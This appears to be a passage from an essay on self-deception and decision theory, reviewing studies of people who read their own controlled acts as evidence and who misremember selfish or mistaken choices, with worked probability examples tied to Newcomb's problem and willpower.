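It is easier to take your own act at face value if you don't notice that you are trying to influence what it shows. According to the Stanford University News Service, Tversky said that he and Quattrone found evidence of this in the cold-water experiment, where people deceived themselves into believing they hadn't tried to influence their diagnosis. Dinamicas Grupales, a website that retells the study, reports that 60% of the students who denied trying thought they had the healthier kind of heart, compared with 20% of the nine who admitted it (presumably two of the nine). If the other 29 students all denied it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, so these figures are weak support.

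The tickle defence requires a person to notice what drives her choice. If Tversky was right, people sometimes have a motive not to notice, because someone who knew she was pushing herself to get a good result would learn no more from that result than Demski's dog owner learns from wagging the dog's tail by hand.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe the mistake as treating an intervention as an observation. A person changes what she does, then reads the change as if she had only watched it happen. The researchers hypothesised that this depends on the situation being vague enough to allow either reading, and tested this in four experiments in which people tracked dots.

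*Effort denial in self-deception* allows for degrees of this. It proposes that people divide their belief between two explanations of an act, that they chose it freely or that something outside their conscious control produced it, and then shift their belief towards whichever suits them. For example, using invented numbers, a woman might start with a probability of 0.5 of having some good trait, which her act would raise to 0.8 if she hadn't controlled it and leave unchanged if she had. If she thinks the two equally likely, she should end up at 0.65. If she lowers the chance that she controlled the act to one in ten, she gets to 0.77. In one of the paper's experiments, women changed their tolerance of pain to get good evidence about the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite.

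### Remembering the act and forgetting the craving

In the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's theory of willpower, people remember what they did but not how strongly they felt tempted, so they judge their willpower by their past choices. For example, a woman who remembers smoking a cigarette last year but not the craving behind it has to treat the cigarette as evidence of how strong her willpower is.

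To illustrate the effect with an invented example, suppose half of all people have a strong will, and on any day a craving is equally likely to be mild or fierce. Everyone gives in to a fierce craving, but only weak-willed people give in to a mild one. Someone who lapses and remembers that the craving was fierce learns nothing about her will, so her probability of having a strong will stays at one-half. If she forgets how fierce it was, that probability falls to one-third, because strong-willed people lapse half the time and weak-willed people always do.

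Suppose she will make an effort tomorrow only if she is at least 40% confident that she has a strong will. If she lapses today, she will lose that confidence and make no effort tomorrow. This gives a weak-willed person a reason to resist a mild craving today, which she wouldn't have if she considered today alone. Not all weak-willed people will resist, because if more than half of them did, a lapse would be too weak as evidence to stop them from making an effort tomorrow. Bénabou and Tirole explain personal rules this way. A rule such as never smoking has force because each exception sets a precedent, and people may keep to their rules too rigidly for the same reason, as misers do.

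All of this is consistent with CDT, because what she does today affects her confidence tomorrow, and her confidence affects what she does then. After a lapse, she would do better tomorrow if she forgot it. But if she knew today that she would forget, as she would with the pill that kept the ex-smokers from giving up harmless cigarettes, she would lose her reason to resist.

### Looking forward to the million

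In *Memory and Anticipation*, Bernheim and Thomadsen (2005) analyze Newcomb's problem for agents who have imperfect memory and *anticipatory emotions*, the pleasure or dread that people feel while they wait for an outcome. They show that such agents can rationally choose an act that seems dominated. In their proposed resolution of Newcomb's problem, the agent need give anticipation only a tiny weight.

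The first section's figures, with a forecast that is right 95% of the time, suggest why a tiny weight could be enough. Before she opens the box, a player who remembers taking one box expects $950,000, and a player who remembers taking both expects $51,000. Suppose that looking forward to a dollar is worth $w$ dollars to her. Taking one box costs her $1,000 and adds $899{,}000w$ to her pleasure while she waits, so she should take one box if $w$ is above about 0.0011, or roughly a tenth of a cent per dollar. (The arithmetic illustrates the idea and isn't Bernheim and Thomadsen's derivation.)

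In this illustration, she has to remember the choice but not the beliefs and desires behind it, or she would be in the position of Eells's agent. If she expected to forget the choice too, she would look forward to the same amount whatever she did, and would take both boxes. A predictor who foresaw this would leave the opaque box empty. (The breakfast pill had the opposite effect because it erased an earlier act and not the choice of boxes.)

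Causalists could accept this reasoning without changing their minds about the original puzzle. The player gives up $1,000 in exchange for a pleasant wait, so taking both boxes no longer dominates. For a player who cares only about the money, the original dispute remains.

Bernheim and Thomadsen also apply their approach to the prisoners' dilemma, Schwarz's case of the two prisoners who betray each other. For some ranges of the model's parameters, cooperation can be almost certain. The mechanism is presumably similar, since a prisoner who remembers keeping quiet has some reason to hope that her partner reasoned the same way and kept quiet too.

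### Remembering more generosity than there was

People in these models forget things, but they don't remember things that never happened. Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, found that real memories can also be wrong in a flattering direction. They recruited 3,190 people for five experiments and analysed the results of 2,235, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks, doubted the set-up or made extremely large errors. (The main results were the same with everyone included.)

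Each participant decided five times how to split a sum of money, each time with a new anonymous partner. In four of the experiments, participants first said what split they considered fair. After the decisions, participants took a short arithmetic test. The experimenters then unexpectedly asked them what percentage they had given away on average, and paid them for accuracy.

Participants who had given less than they considered fair remembered giving more than they had. Those who had met their own standard showed no such bias, even if they had given little because they thought little was fair. In the second experiment, the error among those who fell short was about half a standard deviation. The third experiment took place online and reduced participants' bonus for every percentage point of error. The error among those who fell short was then 0.30 standard deviations, and more than half of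 them made no error.

People who had given more than they considered fair overestimated and underestimated what they gave about equally often. If people who couldn't remember had simply assumed that they gave a fair amount, this group would have tended to remember giving less than they did. That innocent explanation therefore doesn't account for the errors.

To test whether people misremember to protect their self-image, the experimenters had another group copy earlier participants' choices and told them they weren't responsible for the amounts. Those whose copied choices fell below their own standard still misremembered in their own favour, though somewhat less than people who had chosen freely. The bias disappeared only among those who said they felt no responsibility at all. As Carlson and colleagues acknowledge, these people might have differed from the others in some other way, and were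 asked about responsibility only after the memory test. It is more convincing to compare free choosers with the people who copied exactly the same choices. The 181 free choosers who fell short of their standard had an error of 0.42 standard deviations, while their matched copiers had one of 0.11, which could be due to chance.

Some participants may have been willing to lose part of the bonus to look generous. Carlson and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the choices were anonymous and participants knew the researchers could check their answers.

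If these were real errors of memory, participants forgot selectively without leaving a gap in their memory. The earlier reasoning about missing notes assumed that notes can't be false, but a person who falsely remembers being generous has no missing note to make her suspicious. She could still discount the memory if she knew about the bias, and participants who had fallen short were less confident in their answers. But the memory test was a surprise, so their errors are not evidence that people can commit in advance to forgetting.

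In a large experiment, Chew, Huang and Zhao (2018, *Motivated False Memory*) found that people tended to forget negative events and to remember positive ones that hadn't happened. The false memories were related to *present bias*, a tendency to favour immediate rewards over later ones, but the forgetting wasn't. This is roughly what we'd expect if, as Bénabou and Tirole's theory suggests, people with weak self-control have the most use for flattering memories, though a correlation can't establish the reason.

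### Filling in a forgotten choice

The participants in Chew and colleagues' experiment were recalling an IQ test they had taken several months before. *I would not have done that*, by Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, describes that study and reports that people misremember their decisions within minutes. In its first experiment, 300 people searched a grid for hidden black squares and lost a point for every white square they touched. A little over two minutes after the first round, they had to repeat their guesses, including the mistakes, for a bonus of up to $2. They had touched an average of 13.78 white squares in the first round, but only 8.61 when they tried to repeat it.

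Most of them knew that they had left some out, with 60% saying so afterwards. But those who believed they had touched exactly the same number had in fact touched about five fewer. (Another 49 people, who estimated the number before repeating anything, said 7.29 on average when the true figure was 12.49.)

Forgetting any guess would lower the count, so this alone doesn't prove that people forget their mistakes more readily. Sawa and colleagues ran two more experiments, each with 100 people, who chose one of three boxes in every trial. One box held gems and the other two worthless stones. When participants later went through the same trials and tried to repeat their choices, they got 70% right where they had found gems and 63% where they had found stones. In the last experiment, the researchers marked the box that had held the gems. If people had been knowingly claiming the better choice, this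 should have widened the gap, but the gap was about the same, at 69% against 62%. People were also more confident when they correctly remembered finding gems than when they correctly remembered finding stones.

The wrong answers followed a pattern. One of the three positions never held gems, which people gradually learned as they played. When they misremembered a choice that had been right, they picked that position over the other wrong answer only about 40% of the time. Each box was also labeled with the number of gems or stones it contained, and when people misremembered a choice, they picked the higher of the two remaining numbers about 65% of the time. Sawa and colleagues conclude that people reconstruct a forgotten decision partly from what they think they would have done, or what they would do now.

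So some of this bias may not come from a wish to look good. Someone who has since learned to play well will credit her earlier self with playing well, whether or not it flatters her.

For this reason, forgetting is less like a return to ignorance than taking the pill was. Suppose an agent facing the daily smoking decision from the first section has abstained once and puts the odds that it has the good type at 4 to 1. It forgets what it did on the second day, assumes it must have abstained because a good type probably would have, and then treats that assumption as a memory. Its odds rise to 16 to 1, although it has learned nothing new. If it actually smoked that day, the odds should have fallen to even.
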